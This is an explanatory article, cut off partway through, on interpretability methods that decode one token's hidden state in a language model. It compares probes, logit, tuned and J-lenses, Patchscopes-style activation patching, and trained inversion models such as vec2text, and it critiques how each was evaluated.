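# Reading One Token's Hidden State in a Language Model: Inversion, Patching and How to Compare Them

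## What is a single token's hidden state, and what might it contain?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. In between, it computes many vectors, each a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors must hold whatever the network has computed about the text so far. People can't read the numbers directly, so interpretability research looks for ways to make sense of them, and one branch tries to turn a single vector into ordinary words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) inserts the vector into a language model's processing of another prompt and lets the model continue the text. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains an inversion model to write out the text that produced the vector. In both methods, the vector is the hidden state of one token.

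### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b and 128,000 in Llama-3-8b. Common words are usually one token, while rarer ones are split into pieces that may have no meaning of their own. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). The running example here is "United States", which is two tokens, "United" and "States", and the vector of interest is the one at "States".

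The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, which many authors call an activation or a representation. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, has 28 layers, and its hidden states are vectors of 4,096 numbers. A hidden state is usually written $h_i^{\ell}$, where $i$ is the position and $\ell$ is the layer, and $h_i^0$ is the embedding. If the whole text is "United States", then $h_2^{15}$ is the vector at "States" after layer 15.

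Each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network), and each part adds its output to the vector already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ from the MLP. Applying this repeatedly gives $h_i^{\ell} = h_i^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}(a_i^k + m_i^k)$. A hidden state is therefore a running total: the embedding plus everything that every layer so far has added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Something that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative,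 and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. For a single attention head (a layer has several, whose outputs add up) the contribution at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j^{\ell-1},$$

a weighted sum of the vectors at position $i$ and at all positions before it, after a linear transformation. The weights $A_{ij}$ depend on how well the vector at $i$ matches the vector at $j$. The condition $j \le i$ matters most here. Models of this kind set the weight of every later position to zero, so no position ever receives anything from the text that follows it.

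The hidden state at "United" is the same vector, at every layer, whether the next token is "States", "Kingdom" or "Airlines". The hidden state at "States" depends on both tokens from the first layer onward. In a longer text, it also depends on everything before "United", either directly or through intermediate tokens. For example, attention in layer 2 can move information from an earlier token to "United", and attention in layer 3 can then move it from "United" to "States". Only the vector at the last token of a text can depend on the whole text, and the last token of a name is the first position where the vector can depend on the complete name.

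This also means that no single vector represents "United States". The state at "States" changes with the surrounding sentence, so when Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested attribute extraction, they took the state at each subject's last token from five different Wikipedia passages.

There is good evidence that later positions draw on what the model has stored at the subject's tokens. Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

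### Three questions about one vector

A vector that can depend on the whole text does not necessarily preserve it. The vector has the same size after two tokens as after two thousand, and training rewards good predictions of upcoming tokens, with no separate reward for keeping a record of the input. So it makes sense to ask separately about each thing someone might want from the vector. One example is the vector at "States" in "She moved to the United States".

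One task is to recover the exact text that produced the vector. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 16-token passages from Wikipedia and recovered roughly half of the tokens from the single vector at the last token.

Another question is which attributes of the text's subject we can recover from the vector. The currency of the United States is the dollar and its largest city is New York City, but neither fact appears in the sentence. If the vector contains them, the model must have added them from its parameters while processing the name.

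A hidden state may also contain information about what the model will say next. After "She moved to the United States", that might be "in", "when" or a full stop, none of which has to do with facts about the country, such as its currency. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how many tokens ahead one can predict from a single hidden state of GPT-J. In "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the state at the final "in" should lead to "New" and then also to "York". Pal and colleagues placed the state at the end of a short trained prompt, appended the tokens that the model had gone on to generate, and checked the prediction for the token after those. At the best layers, the prediction matched the model's own more than 48% of the time. A bigram table, which predicts each token only from the one before it, scored 20.1%. That is a fairer baseline because the method also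 receives the intervening tokens. The samples came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the 48% figure probably overstates accuracy somewhat for the average hidden state. Accuracy was also higher where the model was more confident in its next token. For the token after that one, it was 26% where confidence was below 30% and 95% where confidence was above 90%.

These questions should be kept separate because an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another. Suppose a method outputs "dollar" when given the vector at "States". The vector may have contained the currency, or it may have contained only enough to identify the words "United States", with the currency supplied by the method, which usually includes its own language model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that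 much of the published evidence is not enough to distinguish these cases. They illustrate their test data with the triple (United States, currency, dollar).

### Linear probes

The oldest of the common tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input. A researcher collects hidden states with known labels, such as those of the last tokens of many country names, each labelled with the country's currency. The researcher then fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_i^{\ell} + b)$ puts high probability on the right label, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. If the probe succeeds on countries it was not fitted to, the hidden state contained the currency in a form that a linear function can extract.

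A probe can only choose among classes fixed in advance, which shows in the results that Ghandeharioun and colleagues report for GPT-J. Averaged over layers, their probes scored 73.8% on the phase of a substance, which has only a handful of possible labels, but 17.7% on a country's currency and 5.0% on a company's chief executive. The probes could only answer with labels from the training examples, and few chief executives run two companies, so the right label was probably unavailable for most companies in the test set. Such a low score is very weak evidence about what the hidden state contains. High scores also need care, because a probe can pick up on a pattern in the vector that the model's own computation doesn't use.

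However, probes can fail to recover the input text from the last token's hidden state. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at a given position, up to three tokens before it, and the one after, choosing from the whole vocabulary. At most positions, the probes could still recover nearby tokens after the early layers. But at the last token of a multi-token name, accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers, for both the preceding tokens and the current one. The same drop appeared at the ends of ordinary words that span several tokens and at the ends of named entities in Wikipedia articles, so we should expect it for "United States" as well. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens, such as "Star" and "Wars", while it builds a representation of the thing they name, *Star Wars*.

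The probes show that a linear function no longer finds the tokens, but not how much of the information about them is gone. A decoder that can work backwards from a country to its name, as a trained language model can, could still recover the words "United States" fairly well from a vector that represents the country. The results of Zhao and colleagues do not settle this either, because their passages are cut at arbitrary points, often not at the end of a name.

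### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Vocabulary projection needs no labels. At the end of its computation a model turns the final hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying it with a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same step to a hidden state from the middle of the model:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i^{\ell})\, W_U .$$

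LayerNorm rescales the vector before unembedding, as it does in the model's normal forward pass. Because the residual stream is a sum, unembedding the vector at this point amounts to zeroing everything the remaining layers would have added. The output is a ranking of tokens, which can be read as the model's provisional prediction of the next token.

Geva and colleagues found that such rankings also contain many tokens related to the subject. For the last token of "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, the top of the list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last subject token, well above the share at other positions. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in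 GPT-J, so most of the related material comes from the layers, chiefly the early MLP sublayers. Among the earlier tools, this is the best evidence that attributes accumulate at a token like "States", but it shows only loose association. The GPT-2 list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", and the ranking doesn't distinguish his country's capital from a neighbour's.

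The logit lens is also unreliable in a more basic way. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 and poorly on several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, in more than half of the layers, its top token is often just the input token again. The trouble is that layers need not use the same coordinates: a direction in the vector that means one thing after layer 5 may mean another after layer 25. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer,

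$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell} h_i^{\ell} + b_{\ell}),$$

and they fit the matrix $A_{\ell}$ and the vector $b_{\ell}$ so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's final output. This removes most of the bias and gives much better predictions. It also ties the tool firmly to the question of what the model will say next, because that is what the fitting procedure rewards.

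Newer lenses use a different correction. *U-Space* (2026) explains that the logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they left the vector unchanged, whereas the J-lens replaces them with an average Jacobian, a matrix that records how a small change in the hidden state affects the final layer, on average, at the same and later positions. The output is still a list of single tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the example of a model that has to use the concept of a black hole as an intermediate step to the answer "event horizon". The J-lens shows "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. Similarly, for "States", a lens could show at most "New" for the largest city, New York.

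Gong and colleagues get around this by letting the model complete such fragments into whole phrases and then scoring each phrase against the hidden state. On 2,400 test prompts and five models, the right concept was among the top ten entries for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens as the starting point. But the model sees the original prompt while it proposes the phrases, so a phrase may come as much from the prompt as from the hidden state.

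### Two models and a confusing name

Turning a hidden state into free-form sentences requires a language model to write them. The *studied model* is the model whose hidden state is being examined, and the *verbalizer* is the model that receives this hidden state and writes text about it. The verbalizer is often a copy of the studied model, but if it is a separate model, it may have learned different facts.

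The literature has no agreed names for the model that a hidden state comes from and the model that receives it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the receiving model the "target model", while Li and colleagues use that term for the model that the hidden state comes from.

| | Studied model | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | source model | target model |
| Li and colleagues | target model | verbalizer |
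| Zhao and colleagues | target model | decoding model |

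## How does inserting a hidden state into another prompt turn it into words?

In causal activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another, overwriting the state there, and measure how the output changes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues later used the same copying step to produce descriptions, choosing the second prompt so that the model's continuation would describe the copied state.

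### Causal activation patching

Take the prompts "The currency of the United States is the" and "The currency of the United Kingdom is the". A model that knows both facts gives "dollar" a high probability after the first prompt and "pound" a high probability after the second. A researcher runs the first prompt and saves the vector at "States" after, say, layer 10. The researcher then runs the second prompt up to layer 10, overwrites the vector at "Kingdom" with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The effect is the change in the probability of "dollar":

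$$\Delta = p_{\text{patched}}(\text{dollar}) - p_{\text{unpatched}}(\text{dollar}).$$

A large $\Delta$ shows that the output depends on the vector at this position and layer. Repeating the swap at every position and layer maps where the difference between the two countries affects the answer. A value near zero is harder to interpret. For example, earlier layers may already have copied the relevant information from the country's name to the final position by layer 25. Overwriting the vector at "Kingdom" then changes nothing, even if that vector still contains a lot of information about the country.

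Even a large effect doesn't show whether the vector contains the currency or only identifies the country. Because the researcher chose the two prompts and the word to measure, the experiment also won't reveal whether the vector contains other facts, such as the country's largest city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues make a similar point about how a model identifies the person or thing a name refers to. Interventions can show that information about the subject gathers at the last token after a few layers, but they give at best a yes-or-no signal and don't describe what the vector represents along the way.

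### The Patchscopes procedure

Four choices determine which hidden state a Patchscope examines: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$, the studied model $M$ and the source layer $\ell$. Five more determine how it turns that state into words: the reading prompt $T$, the position $i^*$ in that prompt, a mapping function $f$, the verbalizer $M^*$ and the insertion layer $\ell^*$. The procedure has four steps.

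1. Run $M$ on $S$ and save the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$.
2. Apply $f$ to it. When the verbalizer is a copy of the studied model, $f$ is usually the identity function, which leaves the vector as it is.
3. Run $M^*$ on $T$ up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the vector at position $i^*$, run the remaining layers and let $M^*$ generate text.

The overwriting in the last step is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

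where the bar marks a vector from the run on the reading prompt. The position $i^*$ usually holds a placeholder such as the letter "x".

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-J can produce the largest city of the United States from the vector at "States" in "She moved to the United States". GPT-J is both the studied model and the verbalizer, and the reading prompt is "The largest city in x". The researcher saves the vector at "States" after layer 12, for instance, and runs the reading prompt up to the end of layer 6. The researcher then replaces the vector at "x", which represents a stray letter at that point, with the saved vector. From layer 7 on, attention at this position combines the inserted vector with the vectors of "The largest city in", much as it would if the name of a country stood there. After layer 28, the model predicts the next token, appends it and continues generating.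 If the readout works, "New York City" appears in the continuation.

Only the inserted vector passes from the source prompt to the second run. The verbalizer can use the words "She moved to" only if the vector at "States" has retained information about them. This is the main reason for using a separate prompt. In an ordinary run, later positions can also collect information from the rest of the sentence, so it would be unclear how much came from the one vector.

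Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on 1,453 items from twelve kinds of fact. They cut the source passages to windows of at most 20 tokens. They kept only facts that GPT-J could state when given the subject's name in an ordinary prompt, so a failure suggests a problem with the vector or the method, not that the model lacks the fact. They tried every combination of source layer and insertion layer, 784 for GPT-J. For each source layer, they counted an item as correct if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for at least one insertion layer. Patching was significantly more accurate than linear probes on six of the twelve kinds of fact, but the scoring makes this result less convincing because it gives patching up to 28 attempts where a probe has one.

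### Older tools as special cases

Several seemingly unrelated tools correspond to particular choices of these parts. The logit lens inserts the hidden state unchanged at the last layer. No attention follows that layer, so the rest of the reading prompt has no effect, and only the unembedding step remains. The tuned lens does the same after applying its fitted matrix and vector (an affine map). Future Lens needs a suitable reading prompt because it inserts the state at the layer it came from, and the remaining layers then combine the state with the prompt. Pal and colleagues used both trained prompts and fixed ones such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about".

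Causal tracing, a form of causal activation patching from 2022, also fits this scheme. Its reading prompt is the source prompt with enough random noise added to damage the model's answer. The researcher then restores one hidden state from the run without noise and checks whether the answer recovers.

| Method | Reading prompt | Mapping function | Insertion layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | makes no difference | identity | last |
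| Tuned lens | makes no difference | affine, fitted for each layer | last |
| J-lens | makes no difference | average Jacobian | last |
| Future Lens | short prompt, fixed or trained | none or linear | same as source layer |
| Causal tracing | source prompt with noise | identity | same as source layer |

The J-lens, the newest of the vocabulary readouts, is defined by a hidden state's causal effect on the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute for each layer the matrix $J_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\partial h_{t'}^{\text{final}} / \partial h_t^{\ell}]$, averaged over a thousand prompts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. Unembedding $J_\ell h_t^{\ell}$ gives the words that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later in the text. Setting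 $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. On prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, they found that the J-lens showed the steps, while the tuned lens tended to skip to the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens list just before the answer. As a check on the readout, they exchanged the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, and the answer changed to "Rugby". The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In an informal replication on GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. The replication fitted the matrices on 30 and later 150 texts instead of a thousand, and the logit lens already works well on GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence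 about large models. Still, it suggests that the J-lens's advantage may not extend to every model.

The reading prompt can also be the source prompt itself, which makes it hard to distinguish reading the state from intervening on the model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this setup to repair failures on questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, could answer both halves separately but often failed on the whole. They took the state at the last token, where the model had presumably identified Microsoft, and inserted it just before the words "the company". Accuracy on 46 such questions was 50%, compared with 19.57% for the unmodified model and 35.71% for the model with an instruction to think step by step. However, they counted a question as solved if any of the 1,600 combinations of source and insertion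 layer worked, while the other two methods had one attempt each. The result shows that a later layer's state can serve as a subject earlier in the sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the method would reliably help in practice.

### Three reading prompts

The same vector can produce quite different text depending on the reading prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a token-repetition prompt to find out what the studied model would predict next, an attribute query such as "The largest city in x" to look for one fact, and an entity-description prompt to see what a name referred to at each layer.

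The token-repetition prompt pairs random tokens with themselves and ends on an unpaired token: $tok_1 \rightarrow tok_1;\ tok_2 \rightarrow tok_2;\ \ldots;\ tok_k$. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is at the last position. The hidden state is inserted there, at the same layer it came from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked how often the top token matched the studied model's own next-token prediction, using 2,000 text samples and four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upward, this method worked better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did poorly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

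This comparison is less one-sided than it looks, for two reasons. First, the tuned lens in the test was a least-squares fit to the final hidden state, a simpler procedure than that of Belrose and colleagues, who fit their map to the model's output probabilities. Second, the token-repetition method uses all the model's remaining layers, while both lenses skip them. The inserted vector therefore gets nearly the same processing as it would have in the original prompt, but without its context. So the result mostly measures how much of the next-token prediction the model can finish without access to the source text, which is a good deal from the middle layers on.

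The attribute query states a relation and ends with the placeholder. It needs no examples or training data, and the answer can be any text, so it can express a company's chief executive as easily as the phase of a substance. But the researcher has to know which attribute to look for, as with a probe.

The entity-description prompt is more open. It lists three names, each with a short description (Syria as a Middle Eastern country, Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor and Samsung as a South Korean electronics company), and ends with the placeholder "x". The model continues the list by describing whatever the vector at "x" resembles. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. For layers 1 and 2, the continuation was "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales. At layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns and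 queens consort, at layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 Diana herself. In later layers, the descriptions take in tokens farther to the left, as we would expect if attention gradually brings the earlier parts of the name to the last token. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, report the same right-to-left pattern for other names.

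Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the generated descriptions with Wikipedia's for the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a question-answering dataset. Word overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the least popular subjects.

The names in the intermediate descriptions may come from the verbalizer rather than the vector. For the last token of "Will Smith", Vicuna's continuations went from the Smithsonian Museum to a rock band to the actor, while those of Pythia 12B began with the weapons manufacturer Smith & Wesson. In the earliest layers, the vector at "Smith" probably represents little more than the surname. Because the prompt requires a description of some particular thing, the verbalizer produces a well-known one that fits. The sequence is good evidence that the vector becomes more specific, but it doesn't show that Pythia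 first represents Will Smith as a gun maker.

### SelfIE and Superscopes

SelfIE, which appeared in 2024 soon after Patchscopes, uses almost the same operation. Li and colleagues describe both methods as taking the last token's state and inserting it at a chosen layer while the verbalizer processes an interpretation prompt, with no training needed. In the notation above, SelfIE is another choice of reading prompt and insertion layer. It differs mainly in how it uses the readout, including to find harmful knowledge in a model.

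Superscopes changes the vector itself. Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, noticed that patching gives sensible descriptions of the hidden state before and after an MLP sublayer, but almost never of the MLP's own output $m_i^{\ell}$, the difference between the two. Their remedy is to multiply this output by a number $\alpha$ before inserting it:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow \alpha\, m_i^{\ell}.$$

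For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers" at layer 5, the description was "Chemical Compound" with $\alpha = 3$, "Rock band" with $\alpha = 9$ and "Band from California" with $\alpha = 12$. Amplifying the complete hidden state also changed the description. For "Alexander the Great" at layer 4, ordinary patching produced a description of Barack Obama, while tripling the vector produced "Ancient Greek king". Without amplification, the right description did not appear until layer 6.

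Jacobi and Niv explain this by features that are present in the vector but too weak for the model to use. However, multiplying the vector by $\alpha$ strengthens every feature equally, so a weak feature stays just as weak relative to the others. Another explanation seems more likely for models that rescale the vector to a standard size at the entrance of each sublayer, as most current models do. In these models, $\alpha$ barely changes what the next sublayer receives, but it makes whatever the later layers add to the residual stream small compared with the inserted vector. An MLP output is normally only a small part of the residual stream, so without amplification the next few layers could easily outweigh it.

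The evidence for Superscopes is also fairly weak. Jacobi and Niv tried factors of 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and some in between, and counted a description as successful if an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.3, a threshold they set from their own observations. Their tool selects the factor with the best score. Because a factor of 1 is ordinary Patchscopes, the search can't score worse than Patchscopes, and each additional factor gives it another chance of a match. A researcher who doesn't know what the vector represents also has no good way to choose between "Chemical Compound" and "Rock band". A test with one factor fixed in advance would be more convincing.

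### Reading one model with another

A larger model might describe a smaller model's hidden states better than the smaller model can. But the two models may use vectors of different lengths, and even with equal lengths the same direction can mean different things in each. The mapping function has to translate. The usual choice is an affine map,

$$f(h) = A h + b,$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ come from a regression. The researcher runs both models on the same texts, collects pairs of hidden states and fits $A$ and $b$ to predict the verbalizer's vector from the studied model's vector.

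Mapping hidden states from one model to another works reasonably well within a model family. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mapped states from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B and from Pythia 6.9B to Pythia 12B. With the token-repetition prompt, agreement on the next token reached about 70% for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia at the best pairs of layers. Inserting into an early layer of the larger model worked best. Using Vicuna 13B to describe entities from Vicuna 7B's states also generally improved the descriptions. Using the larger Pythia model did not, but that model was worse at describing even its own states.

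Li and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the two models come from different families, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the studied model and Ministral-8B-Instruct as the verbalizer. They took states from Llama's layer 15, applied a fitted affine map and inserted the results at Ministral's first layer. Accuracy across six kinds of fact ranged from 0% to 14%, compared with 4% to 22% when Llama was its own verbalizer in the same setting. Ministral did worse than Llama on three kinds of fact, equally well on one and slightly better on two.

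The patching results are therefore inconsistent and don't clearly show that the mapping fails. With one fixed pair of layers, scores are so low even when Llama reads its own hidden states that switching to another verbalizer could barely lower them. Li and colleagues report the Llama-to-Llama setting twice, and the two sets of scores differ by up to 7 percentage points, as much as several of the gaps between verbalizers. They found a much clearer failure with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the verbalizer and gives it the hidden states of all tokens. For countries' currencies, LIT scored 79% when Llama read Llama's hidden states and 0% when Ministral read them.

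The wrong outputs were generally coherent. In one example, the source text ended with "The iPhone 4s can also run iOS", and the reading prompt was "The company which developed", followed by the inserted state. Ministral wrote about the National Cash Register Company and its founder. Li and colleagues chose their examples to show failures, but they report that most cross-model outputs were far from the correct answer. They also say that their training may have been inadequate and that they do not consider such readouts impossible. Even if a better mapping made the outputs plausible, two verbalizers could still describe the same vector differently, and the method provides no way to tell which description is right.

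### What the readout picks up from elsewhere

Patching cuts the vector off from its source text, but the verbalizer's own layers still process it. A state inserted at layer 6 of GPT-J passes through another 22 layers. Geva and colleagues found that the early MLP sublayers add much of the information related to a subject at the last token of its name. A vector that only identifies the United States, if inserted early, can pass through many of those sublayers again and pick up "New York City" there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim that an attribute can be decoded from the vector by means of the computation that follows, and they explicitly do not claim that the vector stores it.

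Inserting the hidden state at a later layer leaves less computation that could add facts, but it also means the verbalizer has processed the placeholder "x" in more layers. Overwriting the vector at layer 20 does not undo that processing. If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, the first generated token is unaffected, because the model predicts it from the overwritten vector and no earlier position can receive anything from the placeholder. When the model then processes that token to predict the next one, it attends to the placeholder's position in every layer. This attention uses the inserted state in layers 21 and above, but still uses the representations of "x" in layers 1 to 20.

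Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. They read the last token of "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna 13B, inserting each state at the same layer it came from. Over the first six layers, the descriptions moved from a kind of pasta to Hilton Hotels to Paris Hilton. From layer 7 on, the model produced phrases such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Such phrases are easy to recognise as artefacts, but a partly contaminated description may just be vague or wrong, which could lead a researcher to think that the state had lost its information about the person. Contamination may also explain why the descriptions matched Wikipedia less well after layer 5, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this as a possibility and did not measure how much of the decline it caused.

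Hussein and colleagues recommend putting the placeholder late in the prompt, so that fewer positions can pick up traces of it. For open-ended descriptions, they suggest inserting the state at an earlier layer than it came from. Inserting it before the first layer would remove the traces, since no layer would process the "x". But a state from layer 15 would then have to pass through early layers that normally receive something close to a token embedding, and the verbalizer would have more layers in which to add its own knowledge. No insertion layer avoids both the traces and these problems, which is one reason researchers try every layer.

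Li and colleagues warn that the wording of the reading prompt can also heavily influence the output, and note that a researcher could look for the same fact with a question ("What is the name of the city?") or an unfinished statement ("The name of the city is"). Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested variations of the repetition prompt on LLaMA2 13B. Five random sets of tokens gave similar results, but a prompt with no examples, only padding before the placeholder, worked less well overall. So the format of that prompt matters more than the particular tokens in it. The test does not cover attribute queries, where a change of wording can also change the meaning.

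Sometimes the inserted state overrides the reading prompt. Llama's own readout of the iOS example above began "The company which developed 12 is now available for download". The model followed the vector's information about the next token and continued "iOS" with "12", as it might have done in the original sentence, instead of naming the company. A few words later the text mentions the Apple Watch, so a scorer that searches for "Apple" anywhere in a long enough output would count this as correctly naming the developer of iOS.

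Patching scores can also change substantially when a test is repeated. Li and colleagues first ran their patching test in parallel on several GPUs, then repeated it with updated code that ran the inputs one after another. Average accuracy for Llama rose from 38% to 49%. They attribute this to non-determinism and conclude that patching is often an inconsistent tool for analysis. But accuracy rose for all six kinds of fact, by 6 to 14 percentage points, and random variation would more likely have raised some and lowered others. A systematic difference between the two versions of the code seems at least as plausible. Until the cause is known, a gap of ten percentage points between patching and another method could be due to the implementation alone.

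## How does a trained model reconstruct text from one hidden state?

Patching needs no training, but its output depends on the reading prompt the researcher chooses. An inversion model is trained for one fixed task, writing out the text that produced a hidden state. To build the training data, a researcher runs the studied model on a large collection of texts and saves the hidden state at the last token of each one. Each text serves as the correct answer for its hidden state, so nobody has to label the data.

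### Training on pairs of vectors and texts

An inversion model is trained to reconstruct a text, such as "She moved to the United States", from one hidden state, such as the vector at "States" after layer 15. The model contains a language model called the decoder. The decoder would normally look up an embedding for each token of a prompt, but here the researcher puts the hidden state, or several vectors computed from it, into positions where embeddings would go. The decoder's layers process these positions as usual, and the decoder generates text one token at a time.

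Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the decoder gives the original text a high probability. For a text with tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid h, s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the decoder gives "States" a probability of 0.9 after "She moved to the United", that position adds 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. During training the decoder always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use it has only the vector and its own output so far, so an early mistake can throw off the rest.

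The loss compares exact tokens, so "She relocated to America" would count as almost entirely wrong. The decoder also can't leave a gap. If the vector indicates that the text contains a release date but not which one, the decoder gets the lowest loss by spreading probability over plausible dates, and it then writes one of them. A reader can't tell from the output whether the vector contained the date or the decoder filled it in.

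### A method from privacy research

Inversion began with text embeddings. A text embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector and is trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. Companies store these vectors in search databases, sometimes assuming that nobody can turn them back into text. By 2020, researchers could recover a rough, unordered set of the words. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) then introduced vec2text, a system that recovered whole passages exactly. Later inverters for hidden states build on vec2text.

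Vec2text has two parts, both built on T5-Base, a small language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The first part, the base model, expands the embedding $e$ into 16 vectors with a small network, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The encoder receives these vectors in place of token embeddings, and the decoder writes a first guess at the text. The second part, the corrector, requires access to the embedding model, because the system must embed each guess. The corrector receives the target embedding $e$, the guess's embedding, their difference and the words of the guess. It then writes a new guess, and the cycle repeats.

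In one example, the passage described the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but gave the birth date as 11 August 1974 and the town as Erlangen, and the fourth guess matched the passage exactly.

On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the base model alone reproduced none exactly. Vec2text reproduced 92% with 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidate texts in each round. In a separate test without that search, a corrector that received the embedding of its latest guess as feedback reproduced 52.0% after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one that didn't. Even with feedback, exact matches fell to 8% on longer passages, which averaged 81 tokens and were embedded with a different model.

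Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and also found the method sensitive to length. They used the inversion models released by Morris and colleagues, so they confirmed the evaluation but didn't test whether a new training run would do as well. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new inversion models for current commercial embedding models. With at most five rounds of correction, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization. They caution that these figures are not a matched replication of the 92%, because the texts and settings differ.

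Text is harder to reconstruct from a language model's hidden state at the last token than from a text embedding, because embedding models learn to represent the whole passage, while language models are trained to predict the next token. We should therefore expect lower scores when inverting the hidden state, even with the same method.

### One hidden state or all of them

Li and colleagues trained inverters on hidden states from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training texts were 8.8 million short web passages from MS MARCO, a collection that Morris and colleagues had also used. Two of the inverters received only the last token's state. One was T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, for which they adapted the vec2text code. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, which received the hidden state in place of one special token's embedding. They trained this one with LoRA, which keeps a model's original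 weights fixed and learns small additions to them. Another Llama inverter received the states of all tokens in the text.

They measured the results with BLEU, a score developed for machine translation. It compares short word sequences in the output with those in the original:

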